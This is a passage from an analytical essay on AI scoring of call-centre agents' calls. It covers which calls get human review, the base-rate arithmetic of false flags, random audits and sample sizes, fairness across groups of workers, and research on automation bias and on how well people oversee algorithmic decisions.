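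Supervisors were asking for this sort of performance before language models did the scoring. A worker in Greece told Dencik and colleagues that managers would tell people they had not been "very empathic", and then ask them to lower their voices and talk faster. Doing all of that sincerely is hard. Researchers use the term "emotional labour" for the effort of producing the right feelings for customers, and O'Brady and Doellgast cite it as one reason exhaustion is so common in front-line service jobs.

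Another worker in Greece said that in the job "you are meant to please the system". An adviser at BT knew nearly all the procedures by heart but still had to follow the scripts, which made his calls longer even though management wanted them shorter. Salaam reports that some American agents get prompts that recommend the wrong solution. Following these prompts may break company policy, but ignoring them may lower the agents' scores for following the script.

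Some workers cheat. People at Teleperformance in Greece put heavy objects on their keyboards, or came back every few minutes to move the mouse, so that the software would record them as active. An agent whose bonus depends on customers' sentiment can do more harm by transferring angry callers to a colleague, since the callers then have to explain the problem again. In the survey by Doellgast and O'Brady, around 80 percent of workers said that customers often blamed them for things beyond their control and were frustrated at being transferred, so the colleague will probably get the bad score.

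Agents who don't adapt can lose their jobs. A BT worker told Dencik and colleagues about an older co-worker, an intelligent man who tended to listen to the customer before starting on the work. This made him slow. He "wasn't ticking all the boxes", and the company eventually managed him out.

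## Which cases a human reviewer sees

An employer that scores thousands of calls can't have people check them all, so its software flags some for review and files the rest without review. Webb (2026), in *What AI Call Scoring Still Needs a Human to Hear*, advises contractors to use AI scoring to "narrow the haystack" and have managers interpret "the needles it finds". This uses managers' time sensibly, but nobody will look for problems the software missed in the calls it didn't flag.

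### How software picks calls for review

The most obvious rule is to flag low scores. Amazon Connect, the contact centre software of Amazon's cloud division AWS, can alert a supervisor when a call scores below a threshold such as 50 percent, according to AWS (2023). On a rubric of 50 equally weighted questions, an agent would have to fail 26 to trigger that alert. An adviser who gives a client disastrous advice about a will but does everything else right fails one question and scores 98 percent. An employer can flag any fail on a critical question, whatever the total score, but this doesn't help if the model wrongly marks that question as passed.

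The low-score rule also can't flag a conversation that has no score. Genesys' *Automated scoring options in evaluation forms* lists a limit of 50 AI evaluations per agent per day, and an agent who answers short chats could handle more than 50 in a day.

Low AI confidence is another common trigger for human review. Genesys withholds the AI's answer to a question when confidence is low, which leaves the question to whoever completes the form. This rule doesn't send high-confidence mistakes to a reviewer. If the speech recogniser turns a required disclosure into a different but fluent sentence, the model may give a high-confidence answer that the agent never made the disclosure.

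Asking the model the same question several times gives a better measure of confidence than asking it to rate its own confidence. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge eight times whether another model's reply was safe, and used the share of "safe" votes as the confidence score. In one dataset, the score averaged 0.83 for replies that people considered safe and 0.05 for those they considered unsafe. Repeating the question reveals inconsistent judgments, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

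AWS's *build rules for contact lens* describes keyword rules that search the transcript for words, patterns or similar meanings, then send an alert or create a task. These rules find an agent who says "calm down" but can miss rudeness that nobody anticipated. Rules that look for a missing phrase, such as a greeting, will wrongly flag agents who said it if the speech recogniser garbled their words.

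A worker's complaint can lead a human to review a call that no automatic rule would choose. In software from NICE, another large vendor, agents can appeal only if they have permission, and must write a justification, according to NICE's *Your Evaluations*. The British agents whom Pannini and Benassi describe couldn't see the scoring criteria, so they would have struggled to write one. Complaints also reveal mainly scores that are too low, because hardly anyone appeals against an undeserved pass.

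An employer can use all these rules at once. A faulty call will still go unreviewed if the AI gives it a good score with high confidence, it contains none of the listed phrases, and the agent doesn't complain.

### What happens to 10,000 calls

Suppose a contact centre takes 10,000 calls in a month and 500 of them are faulty. The model catches 80 percent of the faulty calls and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest:

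right flags = 0.80 × 500 = 400

false flags = 0.05 × 9,500 = 475

missed cases = 500 − 400 = 100

The reviewers receive 875 flags, which take 87.5 hours to review at six minutes each. More than half of the flags are false, even though the model classifies about 94 percent of all calls correctly.

If reviewers confirm all the correct flags and overturn 60 percent of the false ones, they clear 285 calls but approve 190 wrong findings. Nearly a third of the 590 confirmed findings are then wrong. The 60 percent is hypothetical, and how well real reviewers judge flagged calls is a separate question.

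A larger share of the findings is wrong when faults are rare, as with verdicts on single rubric questions. In the table, only the number of faulty calls changes.

| Faulty calls in 10,000 | Flags | Share of flags that are false | Review time | Missed cases | Confirmed findings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 575 | 86% | 57.5 hours | 20 | 198 of 278 (71%) |
| 200 | 650 | 75% | 65 hours | 40 | 196 of 356 (55%) |
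| 500 | 875 | 54% | 87.5 hours | 100 | 190 of 590 (32%) |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 200 hours | 400 | 160 of 1,760 (9%) |

The fewer mistakes a team or an individual employee makes, the larger the share of flags that are false. If an excellent agent makes a mistake in 1 percent of her calls, about six in seven of the flags on her calls are false, while most of the flags on a careless colleague's calls may be right. A reviewer who has learned to trust the software from the careless colleague's calls will judge the excellent agent too harshly.

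### What reviewing flags cannot fix

Even perfect reviewers would leave the 100 missed cases recorded as good calls. Most of the harm falls on customers, but other agents may lose out too, because an agent whose faults go unnoticed moves ahead in a ranking of one whose faults the software detects.

Human review also misses most small errors that are spread over many calls. Suppose one agent takes 500 of the 10,000 calls, and the recogniser gets her closing phrase wrong every time, so she wrongly fails one of the 50 questions on each call. A call that deserves 94 gets 92, which gives the software no reason to flag it. If the software flags 44 of her calls for other reasons and the reviewers restore the two points on each, the other 456 calls keep the error, and her monthly average is still 1.8 points too low. She is unlikely to appeal over two points on a single call.

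Reviewers also won't notice a bad question if they grade with the same rubric as the model. Genesys advises employers to avoid subjective questions, and suggests asking whether the agent let the customer finish speaking "without interruptions" instead of whether the agent displayed patience. The new question is easier to grade consistently, but it measures something different. An agent can let the customer finish and then be curt, while a patient agent might interrupt to stop a customer reading out a card number that isn't needed. A reviewer following the rubric would correctly confirm a pass for the first agent and a fail for the second. To find such problems, an employer can ask reviewers whether a call was good, and why, before they open the rubric.

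### Why flagged calls give a misleading error rate

In the main example, the software gets 575 of 10,000 calls wrong, or 5.75 percent, counting both false flags and missed cases. Reviewers overturn 285 of its 875 flags. From those overturned flags, a manager might wrongly conclude that the software errs a third of the time, or that it made only 285 mistakes in 10,000 calls, a rate of under 3 percent.

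A supplier could make the software look much better by having it flag fewer calls. If it flagged only 100 calls and 95 of those flags were right, the reviewers would probably be impressed, but it would miss 405 of the 500 faulty calls.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) describes using a language model to identify remote jobs among 35,618 LinkedIn postings. About 95 percent of the jobs it flagged were remote according to the text of the postings, but it missed 55 percent of the jobs that employers had marked as remote. It tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and miss long ones that mentioned it only once. The jobs it missed also paid about 8 percent more than comparable ones it caught, so anyone relying on its labels would have underestimated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40 percent. If a model scoring employees' calls similarly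 overlooks a single wrong sentence in a 40-minute call, it would miss the most faults in the most complicated work.

Omissions were also the most common error in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), which used AI to label software records. People checked a random sample of 293 records and all 35 with low-confidence labels. In the random sample, they added 136 labels that the AI had missed and removed 30 that it had applied. Checking only the labels that the AI had applied would have missed all 136 omissions. The researchers excluded the extra low-confidence records when they estimated the quality of the unchecked ones, because records chosen for low confidence can't represent the rest.

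Some products' accuracy figures count a wrong AI answer as correct if the human evaluator leaves it in place. Genesys measures accuracy by how often evaluators change the AI's answer to each question. According to *평가 양식의 자동 채점 옵션*, a version of its help page for Korean customers, the product uses the latest 25 submissions, and if accuracy falls below 75 percent, it shows a warning and hides the AI's answer. If the model is wrong 40 percent of the time and evaluators fix 60 percent of its mistakes, they will change 24 percent of the answers. The measured accuracy will average 76 percent, just above the threshold, when the true figure is 60 percent.

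After Genesys hides the AI's answers from evaluators, it keeps generating them in the background to check whether accuracy has recovered. Evaluators therefore grade without seeing the AI's answers only once its accuracy seems low, though independent grades would be just as useful before that.

### Random audits by people who have not seen the score

To measure the problems missed by reviewing only flagged calls, an employer can have people grade a random sample of unflagged calls without seeing the AI's scores. The employer should mix in some flagged calls so that the graders can't assume the AI passed every call.

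People who see a machine's answer may simply agree with it. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), three reviewers examined 60 labels written by GPT-6 Astra Pro and confirmed all of them. The labels may well have been right, but the researchers rightly describe the result as confirmation rather than independent agreement.

For *MIRROR* (2026), a test of how accurately language models assess their own limits, one of the researchers graded 420 items with the automated scores hidden and reviewed the disagreements in a separate pass. Only one of the 42 disagreements was a labelling error, and the rest were borderline items or answers that software had misread. In a call centre, a misread answer would still lower the agent's score, so an employer should count misreadings as errors too.

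Auditors should not see the agent's rating or past reviews either. In a test Farahat describes, a person read 200 of the postings with the salary visible and then again with it hidden. The reader's judgements of which jobs were remote followed pay about three times as steeply when the salary was visible. This evidence is only suggestive, but hiding the rating and past reviews has little downside.

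A second AI model can't replace the human auditors because it may make the same mistakes as the first. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a method that combines AI judges with randomly chosen human checks. The estimates stayed valid even when the judges were biased or shared most of their errors, because validity depended on the random checks. The quality of the judges affected only how many checks the method needed.

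Gibbs and colleagues combine flags and random checks in one rule. People review every case with confidence below a threshold, plus a random share of the others. With a 5 percent spot-check rate, each error found among the trusted cases stands for 20. The employer also decides what share of all errors it will allow to escape review, and the threshold moves whenever a reviewer finds one. An error in the low-confidence pile lowers the threshold slightly, so people review less. An error found by a spot-check raises it:

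fall = step × tolerated share

rise = step × (1 − spot-check rate − tolerated share) / spot-check rate

If the employer tolerates 10 percent of errors escaping, the fall is 0.1 steps and the rise is (1 − 0.05 − 0.10) / 0.05 = 17 steps, or 170 times as much. After enough errors to learn from, the share that escapes settles close to the target, even if the confidence scores are poor. However, the proof assumes that reviewers are always right, which is false when they overturn only 60 percent of false flags.

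Commercial software readily offers random selection. AWS's *Amazon Connect can now automatically select random samples of agent contacts* (2026) gives the example of three conversations per agent from the last week. In a centre with 100 agents, that makes 300 calls, enough for a rough estimate of the overall error rate, but three per agent are too few to judge any one agent. Managers can also filter the calls before sampling. AWS's *Random sampling of contacts for evaluation in Amazon Connect* suggests a minimum length of 180 seconds, which would exclude any call where the agent hung up after a minute. The software records the filters, so someone can check later whether they biased the sample.

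### How many calls to audit

If a share p of the unflagged calls is faulty, the chance that n random calls include no faulty ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives a handy rule for an audit that finds no errors:

upper bound on the faulty share ≈ 3 / n

If a reviewer checks 300 unflagged calls and finds no faults, the employer can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of the unflagged calls are faulty, or 91 of the 9,125 in the example. If the reviewer checks 100 calls and finds no faults, the limit is 3 percent, or 274 calls. With only 10 calls, the limit is a quarter. An employer that announces that its audit found no errors should therefore also say how many calls it checked.

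Farahat used this rule on 28,500 postings that the model had not flagged and that contained no keyword for remote work. None of the 336 postings checked was remote, which put the upper limit on the share of remote postings at 0.9 percent. The required sample hardly depends on the total number of items, so an employer learns about as much from checking 300 of 900,000 unflagged calls as from checking 300 of 9,000. This makes such an audit easily practical for large employers.

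In the main example, 1.1 percent of the unflagged calls are faulty, so an audit of 300 would probably find about three. Three faults in 300 are consistent with a true rate from 0.2 to 2.9 percent, or roughly 20 to 260 missed cases. Since the model flagged 400 faulty calls, it may be flagging between 60 and 95 percent of all faulty calls. Auditing 1,200 calls and finding 13 faults would narrow that range to between 70 and 88 percent.

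Lawyers have the same difficulty when software sorts documents for a court case. They read a sample of the documents the software rejected, a check that Reveal's *Evaluate Classifier* calls an elusion test. In an example from ACEDS's *there is no one size fits all sample size*, reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 rejected ones, so the true share of relevant documents among all the rejected ones could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.81 percent.

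An audit of 300 calls takes 30 hours at six minutes each, but grading a call from scratch may take longer than checking a flag. Nashville's reviewers spent 11.5 minutes on each call, and at that rate the audit would take 57.5 hours. The auditors would find only about three of the 100 missed cases, but they could estimate how many cases are being missed. The employer would then have to reduce that number, for instance by flagging more calls or rewriting a question.

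The evidence also goes out of date. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, studied this problem in fraud checks and proved that past audits can't guarantee the current error rate without some assumption about how fast it changes. A manager needs enough audits to have evidence, but they use the same staff as ordinary reviews, and too many would use up the time that automation was supposed to save. An employer could audit a few calls every month and do a larger audit whenever it changes the model, the recogniser or the rubric.

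### Comparing groups of workers

Comparing groups by how often reviewers overturn their flags can mislead. Suppose the software wrongly flags 5 percent of acceptable calls in each of two groups, and reviewers treat both groups alike. Reviewers overturn 33 percent of the flags in the first group, where 5 percent of calls are faulty, and 45 percent in the second, where only 2 percent are. The software seems to treat the second group worse, but reviewers overturn more of that group's flags only because it makes fewer mistakes.

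A fairer comparison uses the false flag rate:

false flag rate = acceptable calls flagged / all acceptable calls

Distinguishing a 5 percent rate from an 8 percent rate takes more than 1,000 acceptable calls per group, but people need to regrade only the flagged calls. Nearly all the unflagged calls are acceptable, so the employer can estimate the total number of acceptable calls without listening to them.

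The employer needs the random audit to detect small underscoring, because the audit measures how far the AI's scores fall below the auditors' in each group. If that difference has a standard deviation of eight points across calls, auditing about 250 calls per group gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a two-point gap between two groups' average differences.

A simple random sample will include too few calls from a small group to measure its error rate well. If a tenth of the agents have a particular accent, an audit of 300 calls will include about 30 of theirs, and even if all 30 were scored correctly, the group's true error rate could be nearly 10 percent. The employer should draw the same number of calls from each group, then weight the results by the groups' real sizes when calculating the overall error rate. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) shows how much weighting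 can change an estimate. Reviewers who had not seen the original labels checked 90 of 1,400 cases, with extra cases drawn from the categories that reported a problem. Two of the 90 labels were wrong, or 2.2 percent, but the weighted estimate was 0.85 percent. The researchers warn that categories where they found no errors may still contain some.

Many employers have no data on accents or first languages, and collecting it raises privacy questions. They can instead group agents by office, or by how many errors the recogniser makes on a hand-checked sample of each agent's calls. Employers can use the second grouping to test whether the agents whose calls have the most recognition errors also lose the most points.

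## Whether reviewers correct the machine

A person who reviews a flagged call can accept the software's output without enough checking (automation bias) or reject its advice even when that advice is better than their own judgement (algorithm aversion). Ben Green (2021) explains in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that automation bias leads people both to follow wrong advice and to do nothing when the software gives no alert. A manager can therefore confirm a false flag or assume that an unflagged call was fine.

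### Corrections that made the result worse

Much of the early research was about risk scores, which American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen had people make such predictions with or without a score. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary in *Man and Machine* (2026), people who saw the score did better than people who did not, but worse than the score alone. On average, they would have made better predictions by using the score unchanged.

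*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that Green and Chen's participants relied on the algorithm more when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. Similarly, a manager who already thinks an agent is weak may find a low call score easy to believe.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, measured how people's corrections affect accuracy. They had 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, predict how American teenagers had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each teenager, such as favourite subject and family background, and a recommended answer from a statistical model or another person. The recommendation was final for 108 participants, while the other 184 could change it.

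The 184 participants who could change the recommendations changed 63 percent of them, so they were clearly not rubber-stamping. But their final answers were off by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 in the group that could not make changes. They also changed recommendations that were off by at least 26 percentiles slightly less often than the others (60 percent versus 64 percent), and made smaller changes to them.

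The harm was small, and the task gave people little chance to do better. They had the same nine facts as the model, so they could not tell when a teenager had done much better or worse than those facts suggested. They also did not learn afterwards which answers had been right. A manager who can listen to the call is in a much stronger position than they were, but a manager who has only the transcript and the score is not.

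Professional experience alone does not solve the problem. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment they ran for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to return, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

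About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that gave higher grades to men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two AIs equally often. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this behaviour algorithm aversion.

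Yet this weak influence was enough to reverse the gender bias. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI, that preference disappeared. With the generic AI, they favoured men, having picked up some of its prejudice despite the warning and despite ignoring most of the useful advice. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the experiment for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

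In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals explained how they approached such decisions at work. When their own idea of fairness conflicted with their company's interests, they put the company first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

### Scores that hardly changed the decision

Irrelevant details can change how a model rates a call, so it matters whether reviewers pass these arbitrary differences on to the worker. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this in real admissions decisions at a selective American university. They trained two models on slightly different data, and both predicted admission about equally well. The models scored applicants from 1 to 10 and gave different scores to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants. Admissions officers saw the score from only one model, which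 was randomly chosen for each applicant.

Applicants who happened to get the higher of their two scores were only 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is reassuring, because they would have had a clear advantage if the officers had relied on the score. A modest effect is still possible. The margin of error extends to an advantage of about one percentage point, and only around 4 percent of these applicants got in, so the higher score might have raised their chances by as much as a quarter.

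The university never used the score to advance or reject anyone automatically. The score was a small addition to the essays, recommendation letters and school records that the officers also had. By contrast, a manager who opens a dashboard of failed calls sees the score first and may never look at the other evidence.

Judges do not simply defer to risk scores either. The first randomised trial of a risk score in a real court involved a single judge, who followed its recommendations 70 percent of the time, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. The judge made about as many mistakes with the recommendations as without them. In Virginia, judges paid less attention to the scores over time, which is the opposite of what one would expect from automation bias.

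Overrides can make decisions better or worse. Ben Green cites evidence that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and that they treated black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same score. But in a study of 62 judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, some judges outperformed the algorithm. They were less likely than the others to release people with violent charges and aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict how they would behave. An override seems to help when the person has relevant information that the software lacks, and to hurt when the extra information stands out but isn't relevant.

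### Reviewers who could check the evidence

Courts in the United States decide millions of cases a year in which the person being sued never responds. Court staff in Los Angeles have about four minutes to check each request for such a default judgment against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) re-examined a sample of 92 requests to collect debts. The court, which had reviewed them without AI, had rejected none, although six had defects that should have blocked the judgment.

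Worledge and colleagues then trained 66 law students and had each review 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Some students worked alone, while others saw an AI system's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the case file that they could open and check. The assisted students were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took about a quarter less time.

Students who used the system showed some automation bias, accepting wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students got right. But they caught most of the system's mistakes and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones. For the date of the debtor's last payment, unassisted students were right 78 percent of the time, the system alone 87 percent, and students using the system 88 percent. Assisted students were more accurate than both on six of the seven requirements, though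 their lead over the system alone was small enough to be chance.

People can confirm a defect that isn't there. When assisted students rejected a case over the date of the last payment, the case had that defect 57 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for unassisted students.

The most encouraging experiment comes from child protection. In one Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children in these reports. For randomly chosen families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care.

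Children whose teams had the score went on to have 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm was also lower, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Teams with the score made better choices about which families to investigate, especially in complicated cases. They did not investigate more families overall or simply pick the children with high scores.

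Grimon and Mills think the score helped because it summarised the family's history, so the workers didn't have to piece it together themselves and could pay more attention to the new allegation. The model had no access to the allegation, but the team heard it read aloud before anyone looked up the score. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They had to model this comparison because letting the algorithm decide was legally and practically impossible.

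Two studies of a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also suggest that reviewers correct some of the machine's errors. According to Lee and colleagues, one found that hotline workers were less likely to follow a score when it misstated the risk, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In the other, the workers' decisions reduced the gap between the rates at which black and white children's cases went forward to 9 percent, from the 20 percent that the algorithm alone would have produced.

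### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone. Others require that officials remain free to depart from its advice, or that their oversight be "meaningful". He argues that none of these rules reliably protects anyone. A token reviewer can satisfy a ban on fully automated decisions. Officials who are free to depart from the advice often do so in the wrong cases. The usual ways of making oversight meaningful have worked poorly in experiments. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persists despite training or explicit instructions to check the software's advice.

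He worries more that a law requiring a reviewer makes a flawed tool look safe enough to buy. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, on the grounds that they could use their own discretion. If a decision turns out badly, people blame the official who signed it, who had little say in it, rather than the vendor or the agency's leaders.

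Green wrote about governments, but he notes that much of his analysis applies elsewhere, and it fits the workplace well. Co-op Legal Services said that its tool makes no decisions and only supports staff. If a company that says this disciplines an agent over a wrong score, it can say that a manager made the decision, while the manager can point to the fail recorded by the software.

Green would keep the reviewers, but he wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval. If people constantly have to override a tool, he thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it.

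Some of his critics agree with him more than it first appears. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues that oversight can work, citing drivers who have taken over from autonomous cars in time, but accepts that it often fails and calls for the law to require tests. Walter (2023) would use human monitors only where they have proved effective for the case at hand. All three want evidence that oversight works, and so disagree with laws that allow a tool to be used because it has a human reviewer, before anyone has tested that reviewer.

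A more substantial reply is that the evidence for human oversight has improved since 2021, when Green wrote that the vast majority of research showed people could not oversee algorithms reliably. The child-protection trial is evidence against the idea that they never can, and the admissions officers and judges did not defer blindly. But the Colorado teams had a constant stake in getting the answer right, colleagues to argue with and information the model lacked. Their success supports Green's demand for evidence about each particular arrangement, and it is weak evidence that oversight would work for an employer whose managers have none of those advantages.

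People may also want a human reviewer for reasons other than accuracy. Sele and Chugunova asked participants whether a person should always remain involved in important automated decisions. The average answer was 75 on a scale from 0 to 100, even though the participants' own corrections had just made the results worse. A worker with a wrong score needs someone who can listen to their explanation, even if that person is not very good at finding errors unprompted.

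### What an override rate leaves out

An employer can easily count how often its managers change the software's grades, and may offer the figure as proof that the managers are paying attention. Suppose three managers each review 100 calls that the software marked as fails, and 40 of those fails are wrong.

| Manager | Fails overturned | Wrong fails corrected | Correct fails overturned | Errors left |
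|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listens to the calls | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Picks at random | 20 | 8 | 12 | 44 |
| Confirms everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The manager who listens and the one who guesses both override 20 percent of the machine's scores, but the guesser leaves more errors than the manager who does nothing. A required minimum number of overrides would be easy to meet and could make the grades worse.

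Review reduces the number of errors only if:

wrong grades × share corrected > right grades × share spoiled

Suppose a manager corrects 60 percent of the wrong grades and spoils 5 percent of the right ones. If 40 of 100 grades are wrong, she corrects 24 and spoils three, which leaves 19 wrong. If only five are wrong, she corrects three and spoils almost five, so the grades would have been slightly better without her. Managers therefore help most when they review grades that are likely to be wrong, and as the software improves, they have to be more careful to be of any use.

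Reviewers may become less careful as the AI becomes more accurate. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that more accurate AI gives people less reason to make an effort, so they can end up making worse decisions with a better algorithm.

A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials in Catalonia disagreed only 3.2 percent of the time with RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Only 18 percent of the prisoners it rated as high risk reoffended. The officials may well have been rubber-stamping the ratings, but an official could reasonably agree that a prisoner with an 18 percent chance of reoffending deserves extra caution. To find out, someone would have to examine the cases in which the officials agreed.

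### Judging before seeing the score

Whether reviewers see the AI's assessment before or after making their own judgement makes a large difference. Agudo and colleagues gave 150 people in Spain short criminal cases with witness statements and asked whether the defendant's probability of guilt was high, medium or low. Participants also saw an assessment of each case that they believed came from an AI. The assessment was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. One group confirmed or changed the AI's assessment and then gave their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's.

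| Share of participants who were right | Saw the AI's assessment first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, AI wrong | 37% | 66% |
| After confirming or changing the AI's assessment, AI wrong | 34% | 43% |
| Own judgement in both cases where the AI was right | 63% | 35% |

Seeing the AI's wrong assessment before judging a case nearly halved the share of people who judged it correctly. People who judged first did better until they saw the AI's answer. Then 43 percent were right, not significantly more than in the group that saw the answer first.

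This experiment also shows that an override rate can overstate how well people correct an AI's mistakes. Of the 150 people, 125 (83 percent) overrode the wrong assessment, but only 58 gave the right answer. The other 67 chose "medium", a compromise between the evidence and the AI's mistake. A manager makes the same compromise by raising a wrong score from 40 to 60 when the call deserved 90.

In a second experiment, Agudo and colleagues asked 260 people to rate the defendant's probability of guilt from 0 to 100 in nine cases. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI wrongly suggested guilt, people who had seen the AI's answer gave an average rating of 28, compared with 18 for people who had not. In another of Green and Chen's experiments, however, people who made a prediction, saw the algorithm's and then revised their own were more accurate than people who saw the algorithm's prediction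 from the start.

An employer can get most of the benefit by saving the reviewer's first grade before showing the software's. If the two differ, a second person can listen to the call without knowing which grade is the software's. Reviewers who grade without the software also lose its help when it is right, as the bottom row of the table shows. This takes longer too, so an employer might reserve it for calls that could affect someone's pay or job.

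### What else a reviewer needs

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four requirements for effective oversight from earlier work. The overseer must be able to change the outcome, know enough to recognise a mistake, be in a fit state to do the job, and want to do it properly. Most managers who review call scores probably meet some of these requirements, and the way their work is organised can help them meet the others or make that harder.

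Reviewers first need access to the recording. Worledge and colleagues gave reviewers quotations they could check, because earlier studies had found that this kind of evidence reduces over-reliance, while an explanation alone can increase it. In a call centre, each verdict could link to the moment in the audio that supports it. This works well for something the agent said, but there is nothing to link to when the agent is marked as having left something out. Such a fail is also one of the most likely results of a transcription error, so the reviewer has to listen to the part of the call where the statement should have been, or sometimes to the whole call.

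The assisted law students needed about 37 seconds per requirement. At that pace, checking all the verdicts on a 50-question rubric would take about half an hour per call. If an employer allows only two minutes, the reviewer will have to accept nearly all the verdicts unchecked, so the employer should instead ask for a careful check of three or four important ones.

The reviewer also needs the authority to change a grade everywhere it has been used. Correcting a call score has little effect if the monthly average or the bonus is still based on the old score.

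Disagreeing with the AI's score should be as easy as agreeing with it. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, which copied the design of real systems, participants could confirm the AI's assessment with one click, but changing it opened a further list of options. Many workplaces would also require written reasons for a change, and perhaps the manager's own boss would question it. The Allegheny hotline workers overrode wrong scores even though they needed approval, but they were protecting children. A team leader with 40 reviews left to finish may not make the same effort to correct a six-point error. Asking for a short reason in both cases, such as the time of the deciding moment in the recording, makes agreeing no easier than disagreeing.

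Penalties for overruling the AI can be less visible. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed put their company's interests first without anyone threatening them. If managers are under pressure to show falling scores for someone the company wants to remove, or if the company tracks overrides as a sign of leniency, they will understand that it doesn't want them to overrule the AI.

Finally, someone should check the agreements, because they contain all the false fails that reviewers missed. Employers naturally look at overrides, because those leave a record of a disagreement. The random audits of unflagged calls could also cover some agreements and overrides, with the software's and the reviewer's grades hidden. Regular feedback from these checks would also show managers which of the software's verdicts to be suspicious of. Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study complained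 that they had no such feedback, and Sele and Chugunova deliberately withheld it because real users rarely get it.

### How far this carries over to call scores

None of these experiments had managers reviewing the scores of their own staff's calls. In the one closest in subject, Faas and colleagues asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops were meant to produce better screens for reviewers, so they are better evidence of how reviewing feels than of how many wrong grades reviewers catch.

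The default judgment study is probably the best comparison for factual questions, such as whether an agent asked for a postcode. The recording contains the answer, so managers who listen to it should be able to correct many of the AI's mistakes. They should do much better than people who had to guess a teenager's test result.

I expect reviewers to be worse at correcting scores for empathy or professionalism, where no passage proves the software wrong and they can easily start from the displayed score.

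The manager also knows the agent. This can help if the manager remembers that a customer is always rude, but it can bias the review if a low score fits a grudge the manager already holds against the agent.

There is a bigger gap in the evidence on repeated use. A participant in an experiment reviews a dozen cases on one day, while a manager may review thousands over several years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, looked at 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. Over time, managers might come to trust the software too much, tire of its alerts and ignore them, or learn when it is right, and each of these changes would make a short trial misleading in a different way.

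The incentives also differ. Most of the experiments that paid participants for accuracy gave them a reason to look for mistakes. A manager who confirms a false fail usually loses nothing, because the consequences fall on the agent.

An employer can test its own managers fairly cheaply. A panel first agrees on the correct grades for about 200 calls, and the employer then shows managers the wrong grade for 40 of them. Managers review these calls among their ordinary work, knowing that such tests take place but not which calls are tests, and the employer keeps the planted grades out of the agents' records. If the managers correct 24 of the 40, their true correction rate is probably between 45 and 75 percent. The other 160 calls show how often they change a correct grade to a wrong one. Repeating the test after six months would show whether managers are still listening to the calls.

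## What the law requires of automated decisions about workers

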